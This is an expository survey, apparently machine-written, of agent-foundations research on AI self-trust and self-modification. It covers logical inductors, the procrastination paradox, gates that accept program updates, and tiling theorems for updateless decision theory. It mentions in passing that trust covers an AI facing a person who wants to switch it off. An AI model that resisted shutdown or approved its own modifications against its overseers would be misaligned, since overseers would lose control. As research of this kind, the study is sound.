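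On questions that the axioms settle, the first inductor can learn to trust the successor from its record of past answers. Suppose the first inductor consults the successor about φₙ only on days far enough apart for earlier sentences to be settled, and that 92% of the sentences the successor prices above 0.9 are true. If the first inductor kept valuing φₙ at 60 cents conditional on the successor pricing it above 0.9, a trader could buy bets on φₙ that are void otherwise. Each bet that stands would cost 60 cents and pay 92 cents on average. The theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues on widely spaced days, in its version for expectations, rules out such persistent underpricing in the long run. The bets need a soft threshold at 0.9, as in the self-trust theorem.

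This argument uses only the successor's record, so it also works for a program that is not a logical inductor. Being a logical inductor helps the successor have a good record, because its prices must match the frequency of truth on suitably spaced days. The resulting trust is weaker than self-trust because it holds on average over the chosen days, whereas the self-trust theorem limits the error on every late enough day.

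### Different axioms

Now let the successor use the set-theory axioms ZFC, while the inductor still works from Peano arithmetic. Assume that ZFC is consistent, and let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … be an efficiently computable sequence of sentences that Peano arithmetic can prove or refute. For any computable function g, consider the sentence

"if ZFC proves φₙ in at most g(n) symbols, then φₙ".

Peano arithmetic proves this for every n. If it proves φₙ, the conditional follows. If it refutes φₙ, then ZFC refutes φₙ too, so a ZFC proof of φₙ would make ZFC inconsistent. There is therefore no such proof, and this is provable in Peano arithmetic by a finite check of every text of up to g(n) symbols. By provability induction, the inductor's price for the conditional on day n tends to 1, and the inductor doesn't have to check those texts to become confident. A proof-based agent could also establish each conditional,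 but the obvious way is to check all the texts itself, which is at least as much work as the successor would do.

The inductor does not trust its successor on everything ZFC proves. ZFC proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so the successor's probability for that claim tends to 1. If the inductor's own probability for the claim tends to 0.9, it will stay near 0.9 even after the inductor learns of the successor's proof.

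A successor with a false axiom shows why this caution is reasonable. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it remains consistent when we add the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". A successor that reported only the theorems of this enlarged theory would correctly answer every question that Peano arithmetic can settle, but it would also be certain that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The inductor could not distinguish this successor from one that uses ZFC by checking their answers with its own axioms.

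A successor with weaker axioms creates a different problem. The inductor can accept the successor's proofs, because its own axioms prove everything the successor's axioms do, but the successor's prices are less reliable. The weaker axioms may not decide a sentence that Peano arithmetic refutes, and the successor's price for that sentence may settle at 0.95.

### A corrupted copy

An inductor's ability to allow for a fault in its successor depends on whether the fault can be described mathematically. For example, a copy might work normally except on every hundredth day, when it subtracts each price from 1. The inductor can write this rule down and learn its consequences. On day 50, it might then use the copy's output without deferring to it, treating a price of 0.95 from the copy's day 100 as a sign that its own price on day 100 will be 0.05.

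The self-trust theorem concerns only what the program computes, so it does not cover hardware faults. One could add a symbol for each of the machine's outputs and have the deductive process list their values as they arrive. The argument from past records would then apply if the axioms settled the questions and the questions were spaced far enough apart in time. Like the rest of the theory, it would give no assurance about the next output, even after a thousand correct ones.

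### Leaving the task to the next agent

An agent that trusts its successors too readily may put off an important task forever. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announces work by Fallenstein and Soares on this faulty reasoning, known as the "procrastination paradox". In the usual illustration, an agent must press a button once, on any day it likes. Each day's agent leaves the button alone if it can prove that a later agent will press it.

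Suppose each agent can also prove that whatever its successor proves is true. Today's agent reasons that tomorrow's will either press the button or have a proof that someone will press it later. Since such a proof would be correct, someone will press the button in either case, and today's agent can leave it alone. Every later agent reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses it.

A theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong shows that this danger is general. Yudkowsky calls the result the Procrastination Theorem in a note from a 2013 workshop. If every theory in an infinite sequence extends Peano arithmetic and proves that the next theory is sound, meaning that whatever the next theory proves is true, then all the theories have only non-standard models, so none of them is true of the ordinary numbers. In the example, they may prove that someone presses the button on some day, although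 the only "day" on which this happens has an infinitely large number.

One remedy is to trust successors less. In *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, Fallenstein describes a construction, found with Paul Christiano, in which each theory proves only that the next is consistent. Consistency is enough to support claims that something never happens. If a consistent theory proves that no agent ever presses the button, then none does, because otherwise the theory could also prove, by a finite calculation, that one did. But a consistent theory can prove that someone presses the button on some day even if nobody does, so consistency does not justify relying on a successor to press it.

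This work predates logical inductors, but we can apply it to an agent that uses one. Suppose the agent presses the button on day n unless the inductor's price for "I press the button on some day from n + 1 to 2n" is above 0.9. If the agent never pressed the button, all these sentences would be false. The theory could refute each of them by computing the relevant prices, so their prices would tend to 0. On some day the price would fall to 0.9 or below, and the agent would press the button. So an agent with this kind of deadline cannot procrastinate forever.

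Without a deadline, the agent can put off pressing the button forever. Suppose the price of "I press the button on some later day" is 0.95 every day. The agent then never presses the button, so the sentence is always false. But the theory cannot refute it, because if it could, the price would tend to 0 and the agent would press. The sentence is therefore undecided, and the logical induction criterion allows the price of an undecided sentence to settle at 0.95. Self-trust doesn't help, because the later prices the agent defers to are also 0.95.

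### Programs that approve their own modifications

In practice, designers of self-modifying systems mostly rely on tests. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), builders of working systems have replaced such proofs with statistical approximations. Some, for example, measure each new version's performance on external benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues also prove that no program can decide in general whether a modification is an improvement.

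In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove a similar limit for any automatic gate that must accept or reject each proposed update. In their simplest example, a program is good if it outputs 1 and bad if it outputs 0, and the current program outputs 0. The proposed replacement runs the gate on itself, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. Moser and colleagues also show that even a gate that tosses coins cannot keep its chance of error to one third or less on every proposal.

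A gate that uses a logical inductor fails in the same way. Suppose the gate accepts the nth replacement if, on day n, the inductor assigns probability above 0.9 to the sentence "this replacement outputs 1", and the replacement again outputs 1 exactly when the gate rejects it. The sentence is then true exactly when its probability is at most 0.9, so the probability tends to 0.9. The gate rejects every good replacement (one that outputs 1) and accepts every bad one. If the frequency of good replacements converges, it converges to 90%. The inductor's probabilities are accurate on average, but turning them into a yes-or-no decision brings back the discontinuity that the definition of a trader excludes.

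Moser and colleagues recover a guarantee by limiting both the length of each test and the number of proposals. A program can then run every test and find an update that improves the test score, if there is one. But they also construct a series of updates that each raise the test score and lower the true score. A logical inductor could learn from such a record that high test scores are a bad sign, if the deductive process eventually settled the true scores. If it never did, the inductor would have only the test scores to learn from.

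## Approving a successor's decisions

An agent can trust all of its successor's beliefs and still want to overrule its decisions. Before leaving a decision to a successor, the agent also has to approve of how the successor turns its estimates into a choice. If a logical inductor trusts its later self's estimates, it also approves of how its later self chooses, provided the payoffs do not depend on who chooses or how. When they do, the known results need strong further assumptions.

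### Letting a later self choose

Suppose an agent must choose between A and B, either today or by leaving the choice to its later self. It expects that self to value B at 0.6 and A at either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability. Today it therefore values A at 0.5 and B at 0.6, so if it chose now, it would take B for 0.6. The later self would take A if it valued A at 0.9 and B otherwise, for an average of (0.9 + 0.6)/2 = 0.75.

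This calculation assumes that A is worth about 0.9 when the later self values it at 0.9. If the later estimates were inverted, so that A was worth 0.1 whenever the later self valued it at 0.9, waiting would yield only 0.35. Garrabrant and colleagues' theorem on weighted later estimates rules this out in the long run, and we can use it to derive a general result.

Each day n has the same number k of options, with payoffs U₁, U₂, …, Uₖ between 0 and 1 that a fast program can write down. On day f(n), where f is a deferral function, the later self gives the options weights w₁, …, wₖ that add up to 1. The weights can be shares of a budget or probabilities in a lottery. They vary continuously with that day's estimates, as the weighted theorem requires, and only options within δ of the highest estimate get any weight. The payoff of the later choice is w₁U₁ + … + wₖUₖ.

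1. By the weighted theorem, today's expectation of wᵢ × Uᵢ is asymptotically equal to today's expectation of wᵢ times the later estimate of Uᵢ. Since the number of options is fixed, the errors still tend to 0 when we add them up.
2. The weighted average of the later estimates is at most δ below the highest of them, so it is at most δ below the later estimate of any option j. This is provable, and today's expectations must respect it in the limit.
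3. Today's expectation of the later estimate of Uⱼ is asymptotically equal to today's estimate of Uⱼ.

Together these steps give, for every option j,

Eₙ("w₁U₁ + … + wₖUₖ") ≳ₙ Eₙ(Uⱼ) − δ.

In the long run, the agent expects its later self to do at least as well as any option it could fix now, apart from a loss of at most δ. If δ shrinks with n, for example as 1/n, this loss goes to zero.

A simple continuous rule sets a threshold δ below the highest estimate and weights each option in proportion to how far its estimate exceeds that threshold. Options below the threshold get no weight. With δ = 0.02 and estimates of 0.605 for A and 0.600 for B, the threshold is 0.585 and the excesses are 0.020 and 0.015, so A gets 4/7 of the weight and B gets 3/7. Each day f(n) should also belong to only one question, as it does when f(n) = 2n, so that the day determines which payoffs the rule uses.

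A rule that always chooses the option with the highest estimate is not continuous, and it can do much worse than a choice made today. Suppose A pays 1 if its estimate on day f(n) is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, B always pays 0.5, and the later estimate of A is equally likely to be 0.4999 or 0.5001. A later self that follows this rule chooses B when A pays 1 and A when A pays 0. Its average payoff is 0.25, while choosing B today would pay 0.5. Under the continuous rule with δ = 0.02, the later self gives A and B nearly equal weight in both cases, so its average payoff is about 0.499.

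Waiting may also lower the payoff. If it does so by 0.2, the later choice between A and B is worth 0.55, and the agent should take B now. An agent can use an inductor's prices to make this comparison, but the inductor does not "think about what to think about", as Garrabrant and colleagues say of their algorithm, meaning that it does not choose which calculations to spend time on.

### A reason to bind one's later self

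The derivation treats each payoff as fixed, regardless of who chooses. This assumption fails in counterfactual mugging, a problem Vladimir Nesov posed in 2009. Omega, which predicts the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads.

Before the toss, an agent that will pay after heads expects to gain ½ × $100 − ½ × $10, or $45, and one that will refuse expects to gain nothing. After heads, paying loses $10, so a later self that acts on its current, correct estimates will refuse. The earlier self would therefore give up to $45 to force its later self to pay, even though it does not think the later self believes anything false.

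In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues say that one decision-maker trusts another if it does not prefer to modify the other when given the opportunity. The two may be the same agent at different times, a person and an AI system, or an AI system and a person who wants to switch it off. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them over time. *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski's description of his research project, calls self-trust the bottleneck for avoiding harmful self-modification.

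The two most popular decision theories, causal and evidential decision theory, recommend refusing Omega after heads, so they do not tile in this problem. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), from 2009, recommends paying. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance, had it thought of the situation. It calculates expected payoffs from its prior, the beliefs it started with, without first updating on what it has seen. Such an agent should not need to bind itself, but Demski and colleagues knew of no published theorem showing this, so they set out to prove one.

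### The red and green buttons

UDT comes in two versions. A policy is a complete list of responses, one for each observation the agent might make. In the original version, UDT 1.0, the agent considers one observation o at a time and picks the action a that maximizes

E(payoff | my policy responds to o with a).

In UDT 1.1, from 2010, it picks the whole policy π that maximizes E(payoff | my policy is π).

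Dai made the change because UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an agent chooses between a red and a green button, forgets its choice, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second try. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. Under UDT 1.0, its choice depends on how likely it thinks it is to press red on the other try.

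| Probability of red on the other try | Expected payoff of red | Expected payoff of green |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $1 | $8 |
| 2/3 | $3.33 | $3.33 |
| 0.8 | $4 | $2 |

An agent that expects to press red with a probability above 2/3 presses red. If it expects this on both tries, it ends up with $5 and its expectation was accurate. A UDT 1.1 agent compares the four policies and picks green twice. A UDT 1.0 agent would also pick green if the two tries looked exactly alike, since a single response would then determine both.

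### Three tiling theorems

Demski and colleagues model self-modifications as special actions that always succeed in forcing the policy to give particular responses to particular observations. Each of these actions has a twin that looks the same from outside but changes nothing, as when a robot only pretends to solder its own circuits. To get a policy's effective version, we replace every modification with its twin and write the forced responses directly into the policy. The effective version behaves the same as the original without modifying itself. The model excludes loops and conflicts between modifications, so every policy has exactly one effective version.

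Their theorem for UDT 1.1 needs one assumption, Policy Fairness, under which the expected payoff of a policy depends only on its effective version. An environment may punish an agent for walking east, since the agent could walk another way, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because an environment could otherwise punish tiling. The proof is short. Any self-modifying policy has the same expected payoff as its effective version, which contains no modifications, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

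Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent chooses all its responses in one calculation, so no part of it has to trust another part whose choice it cannot foresee. No powerful agent could work this way in practice, since it would have to decide in advance how to respond to every possible situation.

UDT 1.0 is more realistic in this respect, but the button example shows that it does not tile without a further assumption. Suppose the agent also has a lever on the first try, which presses green now and forces the agent to press green on the second try. If the agent assigns probability 0.8 to pressing red on the second try, it values red at $4, green at $2 and the lever at $10, so it correctly pulls the lever.

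The second theorem excludes such cases with an assumption called Policy Coordination. If some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual one, then each of its responses, judged alone, must also look at least as good as the agent's actual response. An agent that presses red twice violates this assumption, because pressing green twice is the better policy but a single green press, judged alone, looks worse than red. Given Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination, an agent that follows UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. If it took one, the effective version of its policy would be just as good overall, so by Policy Coordination the equivalent action without self-modification would have to look just as good. Demski and colleagues object that, in their own theorem, the agent trusts itself only because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that it believes its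 decisions are good.

Their third theorem lets the agent reason about how it decides. Consider an agent that acts in the morning and again in the evening, and could use the morning to install a particular evening response. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- **Limited Self-Modification:** a modification fixes the response to exactly one other observation, and the response it installs is not itself a modification.
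- **Fine-Grained Fairness:** installing an evening response is worth as much as pretending to install it, on the supposition that the agent would give that response anyway.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure:** the agent is certain that its evening response will be the one UDT 1.0 selects, though it need not know which one that is.
- **Action Coordination:** the agent is certain that the evening response that looks best alone also belongs to the best pair of morning and evening responses.
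- **Faith in Joint Argmax:** the agent values the best morning response, followed by "whichever evening response belongs to the best pair", at least as highly as the best pair itself.

Suppose the agent considers installing the evening response b. By Fine-Grained Fairness, this is worth as much as pretending to install b and then giving the response b in the evening. That is one pair of responses, so it is worth no more than the best pair. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the best pair is worth no more than the best morning response followed by whichever evening response belongs to the best pair. By Action Coordination, this evening response is the one that looks best alone, and the agent already knows that it will give that one. Supposing that it will do so therefore changes nothing, and installing b is worth no more than the best ordinary morning action.

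Action Coordination still excludes the agent that expects to press red, but it allows one that expects to press green. An earlier version of the theorem, in the paper's appendix, requires that learning one response never changes which response is best elsewhere. The button game always violates this stronger assumption, because the best button to press is the same color as the other press.

### Knowing the value of a choice in advance

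Demski and colleagues consider the third theorem a real improvement because the agent trusts its evening choice without knowing what that choice will be. They also make three criticisms of the theorem.

They call the restrictions on self-modification severe. They expect that weaker restrictions would be enough, but not that all restrictions can be removed. An agent that learns from experience cannot find out whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it will not have seen all the consequences at any finite time.

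The assumptions also include the agent's expectations about its own expectations, so it must assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. The 2013 scheme by Christiano et al. can do this without contradiction, but it is not computable.

Their third criticism concerns Faith in Joint Argmax. An agent might later calculate that one particular evening response is worth 0.8, but expect its evening choice to be worth only 0.7 before it does the calculation. Installing that response then looks 0.1 better than leaving the choice until evening, even though the agent would have chosen it anyway. The assumption excludes this by requiring the agent to value its unknown choice at 0.8 or more from the start. Demski and colleagues compare this requirement to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and consider it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

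The theorems also take the agent's evaluation of outcomes as given. Moser and colleagues say the same of other decision-theoretic work on self-modification, which they regard as complementary to their own proofs of limits on what an automatic gate can verify.

The last two of the three criticisms arise because the agent has not finished computing what its own beliefs imply, so Demski and colleagues turn to logical induction. A logical inductor's beliefs about its own prices are computable and avoid paradox. It also has a weaker kind of faith in its later choices. By the derivation at the start of this section, it comes to value its later self's choice at least as highly as any option it could fix now. This result requires that the payoffs not depend on the agent's policy, but UDT is meant for problems where they do.

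### Which early beliefs to act on

UDT needs a prior, and a logical inductor's earliest prices are a poor choice because they can be almost anything. Suppose Omega replaces the coin with a distant digit of π and asks for $10 if the digit is even. Paying is worthwhile if the probability of "even" is below 10/11, since $100 × 1/11 equals $10 × 10/11. On day 3 the inductor might price "even" at 0.99 for no good reason, and an agent that acted on this price would refuse to pay. By day 1,000 the price may be near 0.5, and the agent would pay. Once the inductor has computed that the digit is even, the agent would refuse again, because paying looks like a pure loss.

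One response is to pick a day in between. *Policy selection solves most problems* proposes running a logical inductor for a short time and using its prices to choose a policy for using the prices of an inductor that runs for longer. This handles several problems that seem to require updateless reasoning, but the post expresses doubt that the method offers the kind of insight one would want from a real solution.

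Demski and colleagues want an updateless agent to use later information whenever that does no harm. They illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely at first. Omega tosses the coin several times in front of the agent before the toss that counts. If the first ten tosses all land heads, the probability of another head is 11/12. The right action for the agent depends on how Omega decides about the $100.

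| Omega's rule after tails | Best response after ten heads |
|---|---|
| Consider only what the agent would do after the tosses it saw | Refuse, because 11/12 is above 10/11 |
| Average over everything the agent might have seen | Pay, as with a fair coin |

So under UDT 1.1 the agent takes account of the practice tosses exactly when Omega does. In general, an updateless agent acts as if it had updated on an observation when its choice after that observation has a negligible effect on what happens after other observations and on how likely each observation is. An agent with a bad prior could therefore still learn from later evidence in most situations. Demski and colleagues want computation to work the same way, so that the agent would ignore a meaningless price from day 3 unless it had a good reason not to. They do not yet know how to do this, partly because it is unclear what counts as an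 observation when an agent just thinks for longer.

### Bayesian Logical Induction

They propose treating the inductor's whole price list as the observation, so that a policy specifies an action for every possible list of prices. To apply UDT, the inductor would need a probability for each list it might later have. But a sentence spelling out a complete price list is much longer than any sentence on the list, and on any given day the inductor has considered only finitely many sentences.

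Sam Eisenstat's Bayesian Logical Induction, an unpublished idea that Demski and colleagues describe in an appendix, fills this gap. It starts from a logical inductor whose prices already obey the basic laws of probability each day. It divides sentences into small ones, which traders may buy and sell that day, and large ones, whose prices one can change freely without making the market exploitable. The construction keeps the prices of small sentences, apart from some rounding that leaves only finitely many possible lists, and assigns new prices to large ones:

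1. On the supposition that a later day's price list will be Q, every sentence gets the price it has in Q.
2. On the supposition of several lists for different later days, the list for the latest day counts.
3. Today's price of each sentence equals the average of its prices in tomorrow's possible lists, weighted by the probabilities of those lists.

Suppose φ has a price of 0.5 today, and tomorrow's price list will have φ at either 0.8 or 0.3. The two lists must then have probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, because 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5. When tomorrow's list appears, the price of φ moves to 0.8 or 0.3, as conditioning on that list requires. We can read every change of price as a Bayesian update, with the new price list as the evidence.

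The market can also meet the requirements in a useless way. If a third possible list leaves φ at 0.5, the market may give that list probability 1. It then assigns probability 1 to its prices staying the same, so any change is an update on an event of probability zero. Its prices for small sentences will probably still reflect some chance of a change, which makes them inconsistent with its prices for large sentences. Demski and colleagues conclude that the proposal is incomplete. They also sketch a version without rounding, which uses the probability that tomorrow's list will be within a small distance of a given one and lets that distance shrink to zero.

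UDT would need further conditions, because the agent must also estimate what follows if its policy responds to a given price list with a given action, and sentences about this are large too. One condition would make the expected value of A + B equal the expected value of A plus that of B. Martín Soto suggested another, universal instantiation, under which an agent that gives a probability of 0.9 to "every policy that pays Omega does well" should give at least 0.9 to the same claim about any particular policy, however long its description. Demski and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that some version of these conditions would allow a tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 with a computationally limited agent.

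Soto and Demski had already tried to add such conditions to logical induction in 2023. *Martín Soto CV* lists the outcome as a technical report, *Logically Updateless Decision-Making*, with Alex Appel as a third author. The conditions made it possible to specify a form of UDT, but Demski and colleagues judged it not very good, and the work did not produce a tiling theorem. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, concluded from this work and other discussions that a fully satisfactory form of updatelessness probably does not exist. In a comment on the same piece, he agrees that an updateless agent can decide in advance to let later information guide its action. It will decide against this when its prior implies that relying on the information would do more harm than good, for instance because other agents could exploit that reliance.

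### Later attempts

Demski has since written a second paper on tiling, *Communication & Trust*. *Understanding Trust* treats self-modifying actions as a separate class with known effects that never fail. According to his January 2026 note, *Understanding Trust project update*, the new paper instead gives every action some subjective chance of disrupting the agent's computation. He considers it an incremental improvement.

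Some researchers still work with proofs. *Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) considers a program that must decide whether to accept some chocolate and whether to accept a given program as its successor. The designer wants every program in every chain of successors to accept the chocolate. An obvious design accepts a successor if it can prove that every program in every chain starting from that successor will accept the chocolate. This program cannot accept even a copy of itself, because it would have to prove that everything it later proves is true, and the Löbian obstacle prevents that.

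Payor changes what the program has to prove. He calls a program good if it accepts the chocolate and accepts only successors that are provably good in the same sense. A copy easily passes this test, since it accepts the chocolate and accepts a successor only after finding a proof that the successor is good. The program therefore has to prove only that there will be a proof for each successor it accepts, and no longer that all future proofs are trustworthy. Concluding that the whole chain will accept the chocolate still requires assuming that the proofs are correct.

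*Working through a small tiling result* says the idea is at least 13 years old and the solution is brittle. For example, the program rejects a successor that looks for a proof that a proof of goodness exists. In the discussion below the post, Payor says logical induction is the best way he knows to get computable probabilities with some assurance that they are sensible. He adds that this assurance only limits bad prices to finitely many exceptions. An agent that hands over a single important decision could do so on one of the exceptional days.

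The choice of prior also remains unsolved. Demski calls it "a real cost of UDT" in *Coherent Care*, an essay from early 2026 that gathers ideas for his next tiling theorem. For each decision problem of the kind he considers, UDT gives the best way to decide, but only if someone supplies the right prior, and it is unclear which mathematical truths that prior should include. Evidential decision theory needs only the agent's current beliefs, and causal decision theory needs those plus causal information. Experience may not correct a bad prior, because an agent that wrongly believes an action is catastrophic will avoid it and so will not find out that it is harmless.

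Demski also allows for agents that refuse to pay Omega. Such an agent might care only about money in the real world, so its uncertainty about how the coin lands is part of its uncertainty about what to value. Its earlier and later selves could then share a purpose but have different beliefs about what matters, and the earlier self would have no reason to force the later one to pay. He has not worked this out in detail.
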